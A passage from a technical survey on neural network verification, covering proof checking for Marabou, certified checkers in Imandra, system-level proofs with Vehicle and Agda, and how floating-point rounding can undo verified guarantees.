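A VNN-LIB query refers to a network in a separate ONNX file, so the query's meaning depends on what ONNX means. Roy and colleagues handle this with a "network theory", a list of what any model format must supply. The main item is a function that takes a model and returns the mathematical function it computes. The semantics of VNN-LIB 2.0 is complete once someone supplies that function for a particular version of ONNX, but nobody has done so yet. A working group formed in 2024 to define the meaning of a subset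 of ONNX, but by 2026 it had not announced a release date.

Translating the property can go wrong even if both formats are precise. People usually state what a network should always do, but a verifier searches for a violation, so whoever writes the VNN-LIB file has to negate the property by hand, as Cordeiro and colleagues note. Suppose the output must stay strictly between $-1$ and 1. The unsafe outputs are those with $y \le -1$ or $y \ge 1$. If the file says "and" instead of "or", no number meets both conditions, and the query is UNSAT for every network. Marabou could prove this without using any of the network's weights, and both checkers would be right to accept. One way to catch such a mistake is to remove the network from the query and let $y$ take any value. If the query is still UNSAT, the property doesn't test the network.

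Some translation errors are harmless. A yes/no input encoded as 0 or 1 is often translated as the interval from 0 to 1, because verifiers handle intervals more easily. This adds meaningless inputs, such as 0.97, to $P$. The verifier may then return a counterexample that could never occur, but an UNSAT answer still covers both 0 and 1.

### Preprocessing outside the proof

Marabou simplifies a query before it starts to search, and its proofs do not cover this preprocessing. PICID inherits this gap, so the preprocessing must still be trusted. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues say that preprocessing needs a separate analysis and that producing proofs for it has also been a challenge for SMT solvers.

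If preprocessing alone settles the query, there is no proof to check. A faulty simplification followed by a valid proof is more dangerous. If the preprocessor wrongly classified neuron 2 in the worked example as always inactive, it would produce the same network as the faulty abstraction in Case C, and a valid proof about that network would again support a false claim.

Preprocessing, like abstraction, replaces one query with another. If a combined proof includes preprocessing, it also needs a third certificate, for the step from the query on $\hat f$ to the simplified query.

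The existing proof format seems to contain most of what a certificate for the simplifications that Wu and colleagues describe in *Marabou 2.0* would need. An equation can justify merging two equal variables, and a pair of bounds can justify treating a variable as a constant. For a neuron that is always active, a Farkas vector showing that its input is never negative could justify dropping the ReLU constraint. Until Marabou produces this evidence, a cautious user can switch preprocessing off and accept a slower search, or write a checker that repeats the simplifications.

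### A checker with a proof of its own

Marabou's original proof checker is a C++ program built into Marabou. It uses floating-point arithmetic, and nobody has proved that its code is correct. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with a checker that uses exact arithmetic and has a machine-checked proof of soundness. Imandra can run programs written in a subset of the programming language OCaml and prove theorems about them, so the soundness proof is about the code that runs rather than a separate model of it.

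In 2023, Desmartin and colleagues had a working checker and had proved some facts from linear algebra. In a 2024 preprint, they proved that the use of Farkas' lemma is correct, along with some properties of case splits. The 2025 paper proves that the check of a whole proof tree is sound.

#### Farkas' lemma without matrices

Isac and colleagues stated Farkas' lemma in terms of a matrix and two vectors of bounds. Earlier machine-checked proofs of the matrix version relied on large libraries about matrices, so Desmartin and colleagues use polynomials instead. They write the constraints as

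$$p_1(x) = 0, \dots, p_K(x) = 0, \qquad q_1(x) \ge 0, \dots, q_M(x) \ge 0,$$

where every $p_i$ and $q_j$ is linear. Each row of the matrix becomes one of the $p_i$, and each bound becomes one of the $q_j$, as in PICID's translation to Alethe. A certificate consists of multipliers $c_i$ and $d_j$, with every $d_j \ge 0$, such that

$$\sum_i c_i\, p_i(x) + \sum_j d_j\, q_j(x)$$

is a negative constant.

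Case A of the worked example had the output equation $y - h_1 - e - k = 0$ and the bounds $y \le -1.5$, $h_1 \ge 0$, $e \ge -2$ and $k \ge 1$. With all multipliers equal to 1, the certificate is

$$(y - h_1 - e - k) + (-1.5 - y) + h_1 + (e + 2) + (k - 1) = -0.5.$$

The checker adds up the coefficients of each variable and confirms that each sum is zero and the constant is negative. Imandra only had to prove that such a certificate excludes a solution. With its supporting lemmas, the proof is nearly 200 lines long.

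#### What Imandra has proved about the tree

In the second half of the argument, which covers case splits, Desmartin and colleagues prove that any solution of a query also satisfies one of the two queries that a split creates. By induction, if every leaf is contradictory, the query at the root has no solution. Their final theorem is that if the checker accepts a tree $T$ for a query with matrix $A$, bounds $l$ and $u$, and ReLU constraints $C$, then no assignment of values satisfies the query.

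An error in the paper's text shows why a machine-checked proof is worth having. As printed, the lemma about ReLU splits sets the *upper* bound of the neuron's input to 0 in the active phase. This would make the lemma false, since a neuron that receives 1 and outputs 1 would fit neither case. The Imandra code and the written proof below the lemma both correctly set the lower bound to 0.

The theorem proved in Imandra doesn't yet cover everything a Marabou proof can contain. Desmartin and colleagues implemented the lemmas that tighten bounds through ReLU rules but haven't proved them sound. As printed, the proved function reads these lemmas but doesn't use them. This is safe, because a contradiction that needs a tightened bound fails the check, but it excludes the proofs Marabou writes for harder queries.

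The theorem is also about a list of constraints, not the network itself. If one of the precomputed bounds on hidden neurons is too narrow, the theorem still holds for the list, but the network may be unsafe.

A user also has to know how the checker was set up. The 2023 version by Desmartin and colleagues had a mode that saved time by accepting parts of a proof without checking them.

#### The price of exact arithmetic

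Desmartin and colleagues tested the checker on two sets of small networks, one for predicting collisions between vehicles and one for steering a robot. They switched off Marabou's ReLU lemmas and left out proofs of 5 megabytes or more. Both checkers accepted every proof. The times are averages per query.

| Benchmark | ReLU neurons | Proofs checked | Solving time (s) | C++ checking time (s) | Imandra checking time (s) |
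|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 137 | 276 | 5.40 | 0.003 | 24.64 |
| Robot navigation | 32 | 180 | 5.62 | 0.03 | 26.72 |

The researchers report a slowdown by a factor of 4.56 to 4.76, which is roughly the ratio of Imandra's checking time to Marabou's solving time. Compared with the C++ checker, Imandra is about 900 times slower on one benchmark and about 8,000 times slower on the other. The researchers suspect this is because Imandra uses exact arithmetic and stores vectors as lists, which are easy to reason about but slow to search. How the code runs may also explain part of the gap, since the 2023 version, compiled as ordinary OCaml code, was only about 150 times slower than the C++ checker on ACAS Xu.

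A slowdown of this size matters for large query proofs, but it would hardly matter for an over-approximation proof, which takes little work to check.

### Carcara and Isabelle

Nobody has proved that Carcara, the checker for Alethe proofs, is correct. The reasons to trust it are that it is a mature open-source program written in Rust, it uses exact arithmetic, and its code is much smaller than PICID's. SMT researchers also use it widely, so they have had many chances to find bugs. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues say only that it deserves more trust than most verifiers.

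The current choice is between a verified checker for small networks and an unverified one for larger networks. Carcara checks PICID's proofs in full, including ReLU lemmas, on networks with up to 1,024 neurons.

Translating the proofs into a proof assistant could combine the two advantages. Isabelle is a proof assistant in which only a small kernel can create theorems. Fleury and Schurr (2019), in *Reconstructing veriT Proofs in Isabelle/HOL*, built a procedure that takes a proof from the SMT solver veriT and repeats its reasoning inside Isabelle. By 2021 Isabelle could do this for veriT's proofs in Alethe, according to *Alethe* (2021), an overview of the format. Some Alethe steps skip intermediate reasoning, which the program that reads the proof has to fill in. A bug in the translation can make the reconstruction fail, but the kernel won't accept a false theorem.

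In Isabelle's usual workflow, the user states a goal, and Isabelle encodes it for the solver, calls the solver, and rebuilds the proof in its kernel. An encoding error can't lead to a false theorem, because the kernel proves the original goal. A PICID proof instead starts from constraints that PICID generated, so reconstructing it in Isabelle would show only that these constraints contradict each other. To get a theorem about the network, someone would also have to define $\hat f$ in Isabelle and prove that every unsafe run of it satisfies the constraints.

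### What a hole does to the combined claim

When rounding errors invalidate a Farkas vector, Marabou leaves a hole in the Alethe proof for another solver to fill. The unproved clause is typically the claim that no counterexample has a certain combination of phases, such as neuron 1 active and neuron 2 inactive.

Let $C$ be the clause in the hole. The query proof then establishes only

$$C \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{unsat}\langle \hat f, P, Q\rangle,$$

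and joining it to the over-approximation proof gives $C \Rightarrow \mathrm{unsat}\langle f, P, Q\rangle$. The over-approximation proof cannot repair this, since it has nothing to say about whether $\hat f$ is safe. Carcara reports such a proof as incomplete rather than invalid, so a script that stops only at invalid proofs would treat an unproved claim as proved.

With CORA's abstraction, the rest of the proof is still partly useful, because for every input in $P$ some run of $\hat f$ matches $f$ on the kept neurons. If $f$ had a counterexample, the matching run would be a counterexample to $\hat f$ with the same phases. The proof rules out counterexamples to $\hat f$ with every combination of phases except the one in the hole, so $f$ is safe on every input in $P$ that doesn't give its own neurons that combination. This argument doesn't work for merging by maximum and minimum.

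There are three ways to deal with the remaining case:

- Another solver can prove the clause. If that solver writes its own proof in Alethe, the new steps can replace the hole. If it only answers UNSAT, the solver joins the trusted base.
- A verifier can check the missing case on the original network, with the phases of the kept neurons fixed.
- The tool can refine $\hat f$ and start again. This is necessary if the hole hides a spurious counterexample, since the clause is then false for $\hat f$ even though $f$ is safe.

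The hole may also hide a real counterexample, as may have happened with PICID's one wrong UNSAT answer.

### The theorem that would cover the whole pipeline

Write $a$ for the over-approximation proof and $q$ for the query proof. A fully verified pipeline would come with this theorem, for all $f$, $\hat f$, $P$, $Q$, $a$ and $q$:

$$\mathrm{check}_A(f, \hat f, P, a) \,\wedge\, \mathrm{check}_Q(\hat f, P, Q, q) \;\Rightarrow\; \forall x \in P.\; f(x) \notin Q.$$

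Here $\mathrm{check}_A$ and $\mathrm{check}_Q$ are the two checkers, which are true when they accept. Both use the same $\hat f$ and $P$, so the theorem rules out the mismatches that can turn two valid proofs into a false claim. The theorem follows from three lemmas:

1. **Coverage.** If $\mathrm{check}_A$ accepts, then $f(x) \in \hat f(x)$ for every $x \in P$.
2. **Encoding.** If some $x \in P$ and $y \in \hat f(x)$ satisfy $y \in Q$, then the list of constraints that $\mathrm{check}_Q$ builds from $\hat f$, $P$ and $Q$ has a solution.
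3. **Refutation.** If $\mathrm{check}_Q$ accepts, that list has no solution.

Suppose both checkers accept, but some $x \in P$ has $f(x) \in Q$. By the coverage lemma, $f(x)$ is in $\hat f(x)$. The encoding lemma, with $y = f(x)$, then gives a solution to the constraints, which contradicts the refutation lemma.

As of 2026, people have built or proved only some of the parts:

| Part | What exists | What is missing |
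|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the model file | An interface in VNN-LIB 2.0 | A formal definition of ONNX |
| Meaning of the property file | A semantics in Agda | Proofs that actual parsers follow it |
| Coverage lemma | Arguments on paper | A checker and a machine-checked proof |
| Encoding lemma | Formulas for interval biases | A proof, even for ordinary networks |
| Refutation lemma | A proof in Imandra | ReLU lemmas and preprocessing |
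| Joining step | The argument above | A version in the same system as the lemmas |

The coverage lemma's proof is probably the easiest of those still missing. Elboher and colleagues suggest that the lemma's checker could come with formal guarantees. The proof would formalise the layer-by-layer argument for CORA, which needs no case splits or Farkas vectors.

Proving the encoding lemma takes more care, because the proof has to account for every variable and bound in Marabou's query. Desmartin and colleagues plan to prove the step from a network to its constraints, but only for ordinary networks. For an abstract network, the proof would also have to cover the interval biases.

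Even with all three lemmas, someone would have to combine them in one system. The refutation lemma is proved in Imandra and the meaning of VNN-LIB is formalized in Agda, and neither system can check the other's theorems. If someone copied a statement by hand from one to the other, the copy would have to be trusted. TorchLean avoids this by working in Lean throughout. The theorem is also about real numbers, so it doesn't cover rounding in the deployed network.

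### From a written property to the whole system

People usually care about a network's outputs because they affect a larger system, such as a car that must stay on the road. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) presents a language in which the user writes the property once, in ordinary units. The Vehicle compiler turns it into queries for Marabou and a statement in Agda, where the user can prove a theorem about the whole system.

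Daggitt and colleagues divide the argument into three parts. First, the network satisfies a property of its raw inputs and outputs. Second, it follows that the network, together with the code that converts real measurements into its inputs, satisfies a property in ordinary units. Third, any controller with that property keeps the system safe. Proof assistants are good at theorems about ordinary software and physics, like the third part, but much worse at handling the network itself. The largest networks anyone had verified entirely inside a proof assistant had a few hundred neurons.

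#### A car in a crosswind

In their example, a car drives along a straight road that is 6 units wide, so its edges are at $-3$ and 3. The wind speed shifts by at most 1 per time step, and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25. A network receives the current reading $s_t$ and the previous one $s_{t-1}$, and returns a change in velocity $c_t$. The property in ordinary units is that whenever both readings lie between $-3.25$ and 3.25,

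$$-1.25 < c_t + 2s_t - s_{t-1} < 1.25.$$

A short calculation shows where 1.25 comes from. Let $p_t$ be the position, $e_t$ the sensor error and $g_t$ the next shift in the wind. In their model, the car's movement from one step to the next changes by $c_t + g_t$, so

$$p_{t+1} = 2p_t - p_{t-1} + c_t + g_t.$$

Write $d_t$ for the quantity that the network must keep between $-1.25$ and 1.25. Substituting $c_t = d_t - 2s_t + s_{t-1}$ and $s_t = p_t + e_t$ cancels the old positions and leaves

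$$p_{t+1} = d_t + g_t - 2e_t + e_{t-1}.$$

The four terms add up to less than $1.25 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 3$ in size, so the car stays on the road. Agda checks a proof of this by induction over the time steps.

The network doesn't receive positions in these units. The software first converts each reading $s$ to $(s + 4)/8$, which turns the interval from $-3.25$ to 3.25 into the interval from 0.09375 to 0.90625. Vehicle applies this conversion to the whole property and negates it. If $x_0$ and $x_1$ are the converted current and previous readings and $y$ is the network's output, a violation means that

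$$y + 16x_0 - 8x_1 \ge 5.25 \qquad\text{or}\qquad y + 16x_0 - 8x_1 \le 2.75.$$

Marabou receives one query for each inequality. Few people could tell that the numbers in these queries describe a car and a road, so it helps that nobody has to write them by hand.

Both queries have the same input set, so one over-approximation proof could serve both. But here, whether an output is unsafe depends on the input, which Elboher and colleagues' joining rule doesn't account for. The rule still works if $f(x) \in \hat f(x)$ holds at each input. It wouldn't be enough for $\hat f$ to cover the overall range of $f$'s outputs.

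#### What Agda takes on trust

Agda has no access to the network or Marabou's proof. Vehicle stores the result of each query in a file, along with a hash of the network, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the network does. When Agda calls Vehicle to check whether the property holds, Vehicle compares the stored hash with that of the network on disk and, if they match, returns the stored result. If someone has retrained the network, the hashes differ and the Agda proof fails. This protects against using an outdated network, but not against a wrong answer from Marabou.

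Daggitt and colleagues proved in Agda that Vehicle's translation into verifier queries is sound. They have not formalised the export to Agda, and the compiler that people run is written in Haskell. They are exploring certificates that a proof assistant could check, and Komendantskaya also lists such certificates as a next step. A combined proof could serve as the certificate for each query.

Vehicle is also limited by Marabou, which accepts only linear constraints. One of Komendantskaya's examples is a car that must brake in time to avoid the car ahead, and the condition on its inputs contains the square of the speed. Vehicle reports an error for this property, so the user has to replace the condition with a linear one. If the new condition excludes some of the inputs that the original allowed, the proof is too weak.

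#### A correct proof of the wrong property

The Agda proof catches some wrong properties. If the user wrote 1.75 instead of 1.25, Marabou might well prove the weaker property. The terms in the calculation would then add up to 3.5, and the proof that the car stays on the road would fail.

No proof assistant can catch an error in the assumptions about the world. If gusts can shift the wind speed by 1.5, the car can drift to nearly 3.5, yet every theorem remains true because it only covers shifts of up to 1. The proof also assumes a particular conversion of sensor readings. If the car's software computes $(s + 5)/10$, a reading of 3.25 reaches the network as 0.825, while the proof assumes 0.90625. Someone who knows the car has to check the written property against it, which is easier when the property is in metres.

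## Does the guarantee hold for the network as it runs on a computer?

The theorem that would cover the whole pipeline is about real numbers, but a deployed network uses floating-point numbers. These have a fixed number of digits, so the computer rounds most results. Occasionally the rounded output is unsafe even though the exact output is safe.

### How rounding changes an output

Networks usually run in single precision, which keeps 24 binary digits of each number. Double precision keeps 53. Just above $2^{53}$, neighbouring double-precision numbers are 2 apart, so a computer cannot store $2^{53} + 1$ and rounds it to $2^{53}$. The order of the operations then matters:

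$$(2^{53} + 1) - 2^{53} = 0, \qquad (2^{53} - 2^{53}) + 1 = 1.$$

The exact answer is 1 in both cases.

Rounding can also break properties that clearly hold in exact arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, an activation function that computes $x/(|x| + 1)$. Its exact value never falls as $x$ grows. In single precision, however, it returns 0.9375 for $x = 15$ but about 0.93749994 for an input roughly 0.000003 larger. The computer rounds up the denominator for the larger input, which makes the quotient smaller.

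The order of additions depends on the software library and the processor. ONNX files don't specify such details, as Manino and colleagues point out, so the file that both proofs start from doesn't fully determine which function the computer computes.

*TorchLean* distinguishes theoretical from practical soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if an UNSAT answer means that the real-number network is safe. It is practically sound if the answer also holds for the network as it runs in deployment. According to *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026), CORA, Marabou, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum all assume that the network runs in real arithmetic. Even without bugs, these tools would be only theoretically sound.

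### Verified claims that rounding has undone

Jia and Rinard (2020) gave an early demonstration in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier, to prove that image classifiers give the same answer for every small change to an image. They darkened each test image until the verifier could only just prove this, then searched for one of these small changes that altered the classification on a real machine.

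The experiment covered 32 images from each of two datasets on five implementations of the same network, two for ordinary processors and three for graphics processors. The search succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases, at least eight times on every implementation. The most vulnerable implementation, with 32 of the successes, used the Winograd algorithm, a fast way to compute convolutions that has larger rounding errors.

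Leaving some slack, for example by verifying changes up to 0.1 and claiming safety only up to 0.09999, might avoid the problem, but Jia and Rinard reject this because nothing guarantees that the slack is large enough. They did find that slack helps in practice. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, proved 29 of the 32 original digit images robust but none of the darkened ones, so it made no false claims about those. But they could make CROWN fail too when they could choose the network's weights.

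An abstract network has the same kind of accidental slack, because CORA's bias intervals may be wide enough to absorb the rounding. However, if CORA deletes only neurons that always output 0, the intervals have zero width and can't absorb any rounding.

#### Exact arithmetic in the checker

Imandra and Carcara check proofs in exact arithmetic, which prevents rounding errors in the checker but not in the network. Suppose a network computes its output as $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$, and outputs below 0.5 are unsafe. An exact checker would correctly accept a proof that the output is 1, because the proof describes the network in exact arithmetic. If the deployed network adds from left to right in double precision, it outputs 0, which is unsafe.

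Murray found such failures in a certifier that has a machine-checked soundness proof and uses only exact fractions. The certifier relies on a Lipschitz constant, a number that limits how fast a function can change. Let $m$ be the network's score for its chosen class minus its score for a competing class. If $m$ can change by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the choice is safe within distance $\varepsilon$ when $m > L\varepsilon$. This test is conservative because $L$ has to hold everywhere, but that was not always enough to offset the rounding.

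The guarantee nearly held for three normally trained image classifiers. A search found false certificates only at tiny distances, between about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ and $2 \times 10^{-6}$. At the distances people use, between 0.141 and 0.3, a search over ordinary images found none, though it could have missed some.

Murray then considered an attacker who can choose the weights. The altered networks compute almost the same real-number function as the originals and classify almost as accurately, but their rounding errors are about a million times larger. The certifier still issued certificates for 9,549 of 10,000 digit images, and 24 of those certificates were false. For two other datasets, the search found 204 and 370 false certificates, or 2.5% and 7.9% of those issued.

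An attacker can also build a backdoor that is triggered by the computing environment rather than by a special input. Murray describes backdoors that depend on the order of summation or the numerical precision. A network with such a backdoor can behave well when tested on one machine and badly when deployed on another. A combined proof about real numbers wouldn't reveal this, because both machines start from the same weights.

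Rounding is therefore a minor concern for a normally trained network with a comfortable safety margin. It matters much more if the network comes from an untrusted source or the proof leaves almost no margin.

### Rounding as one more abstraction step

The repair has the same form as the over-approximation proof. Let $\tilde f$ be the network as it runs, and let $f_\rho$ be a real-number network with the same weights, whose bias intervals are wide enough to contain every rounding error. If $\hat f$ covers $f_\rho$, then

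$$\tilde f(x) \in f_\rho(x) \subseteq \hat f(x)$$

for every floating-point input $x$ in $P$. The query proof shows that $\hat f(x)$ contains no unsafe output, so the running network has none either.

#### The interval for one neuron

A neuron with weights $w_i$ and bias $b$ receives values $\tilde h_1, \dots, \tilde h_n$ from the running network. In the standard error model that Murray uses, the computer returns the exact result of each operation times $1 + \delta$, where $|\delta| \le u$ and $u = 2^{-24}$ in single precision. Multiplication can add another tiny error when the result is extremely close to zero.

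Each product $w_i \tilde h_i$ goes through one rounded multiplication and at most $n - 1$ rounded additions. The computed sum $\tilde v$ therefore satisfies

$$\Big|\tilde v - \sum_i w_i \tilde h_i\Big| \le \gamma_n \sum_i |w_i|\,|\tilde h_i| + a_n, \qquad \gamma_n = (1 + u)^n - 1,$$

where $a_n$ collects the tiny errors near zero. The bound holds for every order of addition.

Adding the bias rounds once more, which changes the result by at most $u\,|\tilde v + b|$. Suppose $|\tilde h_i|$ never exceeds $H_i$, and write $S = \sum_i |w_i| H_i$. Then $|\tilde v|$ is at most $(1 + \gamma_n) S + a_n$, so the total error is at most

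$$\gamma_n S + a_n + u\big((1 + \gamma_n) S + a_n + |b|\big) = \gamma_{n+1} S + u\,|b| + (1 + u)\,a_n.$$

Call this bound $\rho$. The running neuron's input to ReLU is exactly what a real-number neuron would have with some bias between $b - \rho$ and $b + \rho$. ReLU involves no rounding, so the outputs match too. Applying this to each layer in turn proves that $\tilde f(x) \in f_\rho(x)$, just as the direct argument proved that CORA's network covers $f$.

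The bounds $H_i$ have to hold for the running network, not only for $f$. A checker can compute them layer by layer, using each layer's widened intervals to find the bounds and the value of $\rho$ for the next. It must also confirm that no intermediate result can exceed the largest floating-point number, because the error model fails after an overflow.

#### What changes in the combined proof

To account for rounding, Elboher and colleagues' triv-abs rule would add $[-\rho, \rho]$ to each bias instead of $[0, 0]$, and compute $\rho$ separately for each neuron. When CORA deletes neurons, it would have to add their contribution to this interval instead of replacing the interval. $\rho$ must be computed with an $n$ that includes the deleted neurons, because the deployed network still has them.

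The network from the worked example shows the size of the effect. It computes $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$ and $y = 1 + h_1 - 4h_2$ for $x$ between 0 and 1. In single precision, leaving out negligible terms, the intervals are as follows:

| Neuron | $n$ | $S$ | $\lvert b\rvert$ | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | $2u$ |
| $h_2$ | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | $2.5u$ |
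| $y$ | 2 | $1 \cdot 1 + 4 \cdot 0.5 = 3$ | 1 | $3u \cdot 3 + u = 10u$ |

When CORA deletes $h_2$, the interval $[-2, 0]$ becomes $[-2 - 20u,\, 10u]$. Half of the extra $20u$ at the lower end comes from rounding in $h_2$, multiplied by the weight of $-4$, and half from rounding in $y$. In Case A, where outputs of $-1.5$ or less are unsafe, the largest value in the Farkas check rises from $-0.5$ to about $-0.499999$. It is still negative, so the same vector proves that the running network is safe.

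Lower precision makes $\rho$ much larger. For a neuron with 50 inputs, $\gamma_{51}$ is about 0.000003 in single precision and 0.025 in half precision, which keeps 11 binary digits. With 3,072 inputs, the number in a small colour image, the half-precision value is about 3.5, so the error bound is larger than $S$.

The intervals also make the query harder. With the extra-input encoding, an ACAS Xu network would need 305 additional inputs, one for each hidden and output neuron.

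It may take less work to keep the real-number network and enlarge the unsafe set. In the example, the running output differs from the exact one by at most about $2u + 4 \cdot 2.5u + 10u = 22u$, or 0.0000013, so it is enough to prove that the exact output stays above $-1.49999$. The original Farkas vector proves this. But the margin has to allow for the worst error in every layer at once, and each layer's weights can magnify the errors from the layer before.

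With either approach, the input set must contain the numbers the network actually receives. If software converts sensor readings into inputs, that conversion also rounds.

### Methods that account for rounding

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP*, use the first approach. Their tool, FMIPVerify, replaces the floating-point network with a network of real-number intervals and verifies that network by mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), a method for solving linear constraints where some variables must be whole numbers. They report that FMIPVerify verifies the robustness of floating-point ReLU networks significantly better than MIPVerify. According to Murray, they tested it on networks for images of only 7 by 7 pixels.

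The intervals are valid only for the precision and the kind of rounding they model. The solver can also introduce errors, since MILP solvers typically use floating-point arithmetic, as Jia and Rinard note. Checking the query proof with a separate program in exact arithmetic would remove this second problem.

#### A Lipschitz test with a rounding margin

Murray uses a single margin. The certifier bounds the total deviation of each layer $\ell$ by

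$$D_\ell = \alpha_\ell D_{\ell-1} + \beta_\ell, \qquad D_0 = 0.$$

The factor $\alpha_\ell$ limits how much the layer can stretch an existing deviation, and $\beta_\ell$ limits the new rounding error. At the output, these bounds give two margins. $E_{\mathrm{ctr}}$ covers the input $x$ that the user wants to certify, and $E_{\mathrm{ball}}$ covers every other input within distance $\varepsilon$. The test becomes

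$$\tilde m - L\varepsilon - E_{\mathrm{ctr}} - E_{\mathrm{ball}} > 0,$$

where $\tilde m$ is the score difference that the running network produces at $x$. Both margins are necessary because the Lipschitz constant applies only to the real-number network. The argument has to go from the running network to the exact one at $x$, and back again at the other input.

The certifier can tighten the margins before deployment by also running the network in double precision and measuring the difference. The table gives the share of test inputs it certified in single precision:

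| Network | Ignoring rounding | With rounding margins | With measured margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| EMNIST-ByClass (characters, 62 classes) | 86.2% | 85.0% | 85.7% |
| EMNIST-Balanced (characters, 47 classes) | 77.8% | 74.1% | 76.2% |

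Rounding errors grow with the size of the input values, and CIFAR-10 inputs are very large compared with the small changes the certifier has to rule out. Network size doesn't explain the large loss on CIFAR-10, because the EMNIST-ByClass network has the same hidden layers and loses only about one percentage point. In half precision, the certifier could not certify a single input on any of the networks.

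The certifier rejected every false certificate that Murray had found earlier, and it takes only a few milliseconds per input. Its theory has a machine-checked proof, but the program, about 2,000 lines of Python, does not. The certifier proves only that nearby inputs receive the same class, so it can't replace Marabou for general queries.

Murray compared it with GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors that adds a rounding error to every product in its analysis. On CIFAR-10, the share of images that the network classified correctly and GPUPoly verified fell from 41.3% to 3.0% once the analysis allowed for single-precision rounding, even though the setup underestimated that rounding. On EMNIST-Balanced, the share fell from 54.5% to 0.7%. These losses suggest that using a separate interval for each neuron could also make an abstract network too imprecise, although Marabou's case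 splits might recover some of the precision.

The certifier assumes that the processor rounds every operation separately to the nearest number in the stated format and keeps very small results instead of replacing them with zero. TensorFlow, a common machine learning library, does replace them with zero in single precision. Murray extends the theory to this case on paper, without a machine-checked proof. The theory doesn't cover operations that a processor fuses into one step, special hardware routines or accelerators with reduced precision.

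#### Rounding inside the solver

*Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, a July 2026 workshop paper by Tsao and Talbot, describes JET, which guards against rounding errors in the solver's own arithmetic. JET keeps an interval for every variable, rounds lower ends down and upper ends up, and splits the input set until it finds a counterexample or rules one out in every piece. It needs a processor that lets the program choose the rounding direction. JET can do this on graphics processors, whereas PyRAT's graphics version relies on PyTorch, which doesn't offer that choice.

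Tsao and Talbot ran JET and four other verifiers on nine SAT ReLU instances, with a limit of five minutes each. They switched off the quick searches for counterexamples that some verifiers run first. α,β-CROWN gave three wrong UNSAT answers on two of the instances across its CPU and GPU runs, and PyRAT's GPU version gave two. Tsao and Talbot attribute the errors to rounding, but the test doesn't distinguish rounding errors from ordinary bugs. JET made no mistakes, but it settled only two instances, answering SAT on both, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about its UNSAT answers.

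JET's intervals are meant to contain the exact values, which may differ from what the deployed network computes. Suppose a solver computes $1 + 1$ and then adds $2^{53}$. Double precision can store both results exactly, so the interval contains only $2^{53} + 2$. A deployed network that starts with $2^{53}$ and adds 1 twice rounds down both times and outputs $2^{53}$, which is outside the interval. JET would still need a margin for the network's own rounding.

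#### Verifying the code or changing the network

An alternative is to verify the program that runs instead of the real-number network. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 tasks written in C, from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers gave the correct answer on 11% of the tasks and a wrong one on 3%. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. This approach also requires assumptions about the mathematical library, because the results of functions such as $\tanh$ vary between implementations.

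The other option is to change the network so that rounding errors can be removed completely. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting activations to multiples of some number $s_0$ and weights to multiples of $s_1$. Every exact sum of products is then a multiple of $s_0 s_1$. If the computer's error is always less than half of $s_0 s_1$, rounding the sum to the nearest such multiple recovers the exact value. The verifier and the deployed network can then use the same function, and a loose bound on the error is enough. However, the network has to be built this way from the start. The combined proof also has to cover the steps that round activations to multiples of $s_0$, which the ReLU rules in Marabou's proofs don't describe.

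## What other ways are there to get one guarantee from several steps?

A combined proof treats the abstraction tool and the verifier as untrusted and checks their output on every run. Researchers have also tried three other approaches: proving a method correct once for all networks, giving every tool the same definition of the network, and merging the evidence from all steps into a single proof about the original system.

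### Proving the method once

The layer-by-layer argument that CORA's network covers $f$ works for every network. If someone proved it about CORA's code, individual runs would no longer need an over-approximation proof. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) presents ProveSound, a tool that automates such proofs for verifiers based on abstract interpretation.

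Such a verifier has a rule for each operation in a network, called an abstract transformer. The transformer for ReLU, for example, takes bounds on a neuron's input and returns bounds on its output. Write $g$ for the operation, $g^\sharp$ for its transformer, $a$ for the bounds before the operation and $\gamma(a)$ for the set of values they allow. The transformer is sound if

$$\forall a.\; \forall c \subseteq \gamma(a).\; g(c) \subseteq \gamma(g^\sharp(a)).$$

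If every transformer is sound, the final bounds contain every output the network can produce, whatever its weights and however many layers it has.

The difficulty is that a transformer may depend on the network around it. For each neuron $n$, DeepPoly stores numbers $l$ and $u$ and linear expressions $L$ and $U$, with $l \le n \le u$ and $L \le n \le U$. The expressions can refer to neurons anywhere in the network. A graph that connects every neuron to every other could represent all networks at once, but with 10,000 neurons it would have about 100 million edges, far too many for a solver.

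#### The symbolic network

ProveSound works on a much smaller symbolic network, which contains only the neurons that a transformer uses. The user describes the transformers in ConstraintFlow, a small language made for this purpose. DeepPoly's rules for linear layers and ReLU take about 20 lines.

For ReLU, the symbolic network starts with one input neuron $p$ and one output neuron $c$, whose values and bounds are unknown. If the transformer needs the individual terms of an expression such as $U$, ProveSound expands it to $r_0 + r_1 n_1 + r_2 n_2 + \dots$ and adds the neurons $n_1, n_2, \dots$ with unknown bounds. ProveSound assumes nothing about where these neurons are or how they connect, so the result holds in any network that contains them.

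ProveSound then asks the SMT solver Z3 whether the bounds can be correct before the operation and wrong after it. Take the upper line of the triangle relaxation, which applies when $l < 0 < u$:

$$c \le \frac{u(p - l)}{u - l}.$$

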